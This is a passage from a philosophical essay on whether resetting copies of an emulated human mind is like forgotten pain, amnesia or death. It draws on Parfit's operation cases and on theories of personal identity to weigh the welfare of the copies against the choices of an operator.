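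A patient who learns that the operation is still to come will dread it, although he knows he will forget that hour too. He would have nothing to dread if forgetting cancelled the pain, so the case isn't evidence that forgotten pain doesn't count. Parfit then changes the case so that the patient remembers being in pain yesterday, but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and the operation is over, or he suffered for two and has another hour to come. Most people would still prefer the five hours, so they are relieved because the pain is over, not because they have forgotten it.

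Parfit also points out that someone about to die has reason to care if their death will be painful, even though they will never remember the pain. A copy in the last hour of a bad session is in much the same position.

Some writers believe that a "double dose of amnesia" is as good as an anaesthetic. They mean that a person can ignore future pain if they won't remember their life during the pain or the pain afterwards. Parfit calls this view controversial, and it doesn't apply to the copies, who remember the original human's life while they work. An operator could remove those memories from the start state, but this would also remove much of the experience behind the person's judgement, and a worker who doesn't know who she is can still be terrified.

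The preference for pain to be in the past may be a mistake. Kauppinen's *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias* describes recent arguments that this preference is irrational, and concludes that they justify only a limited rejection of it. In *An interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit suggests that past and future experiences deserve equal concern if the passage of time is an illusion. Even if the preference is rational, it doesn't excuse an operator for running the tree, because any suffering by the copies is still in the future when the operator decides.

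### Whether a reset is amnesia or death

When Parfit's patient forgets his operation, the brain that suffered still exists, but after a reset, the next copy starts from the saved file. The reset might therefore leave a gap in one individual's memory, or it might end one individual and start another.

On some theories, a person survives as long as enough of the same brain or body does. For an emulation, the nearest equivalent to a brain or body is the computer it runs on. Reloading the start state on the same computer might then be amnesia, while loading it on another would be death. That seems arbitrary, since neither the old copy nor the new one could tell the difference.

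Other theories base personal identity on continuity of memory, character and intentions. Each copy has nearly all the memories of the last one, but both got them from the saved file, and nothing from the finished session carries over to the next. The tree can also run a thousand copies at once. If each were the same person as the original human, they would all be the same person, even though one is terrified while another is bored. Most philosophers who accept this kind of theory would therefore have to treat the copies as different people, or as separate branches of one person's life.

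For someone who believes in souls, whether a copy survives a reset may have a definite answer that no test could reveal. But on Parfit's reductionist view, a person's survival consists of more ordinary facts about bodies and minds. Once we know how much memory and character continues, and how, there may be nothing further to discover about whether the copy survives. A reset destroys a day of thoughts while other copies keep 40 years of memories, so the loss is closer to amnesia than to death. A copy that badly wanted to finish a thought has still lost something, and Velleman would add that an early death can spoil a person's life story.

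The total depends heavily on these answers. If every reset is a death, the example tree contains 1.1 billion deaths, and 111,000 days of severe distress may be the smaller problem. If every reset is amnesia, nobody dies, but a single person has lived through all those days, forgotten each one, and can object to 304 years of severe distress. Even someone who refuses to combine different people's claims can usually add up what happens to one person. A defender of resets who calls them amnesia to avoid the deaths can therefore no longer reply that nobody suffers for more than a day. Reductionists can avoid this choice by comparing how closely the sessions are connected, but they then have to say how much weight to give a weak connection.

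An operator could make death less of a worry by saving each session's final state instead of deleting it. The copy would then be paused, and someone could resume it later. However, the saved state would include any distress, so whoever resumed the copy would need to have help ready.
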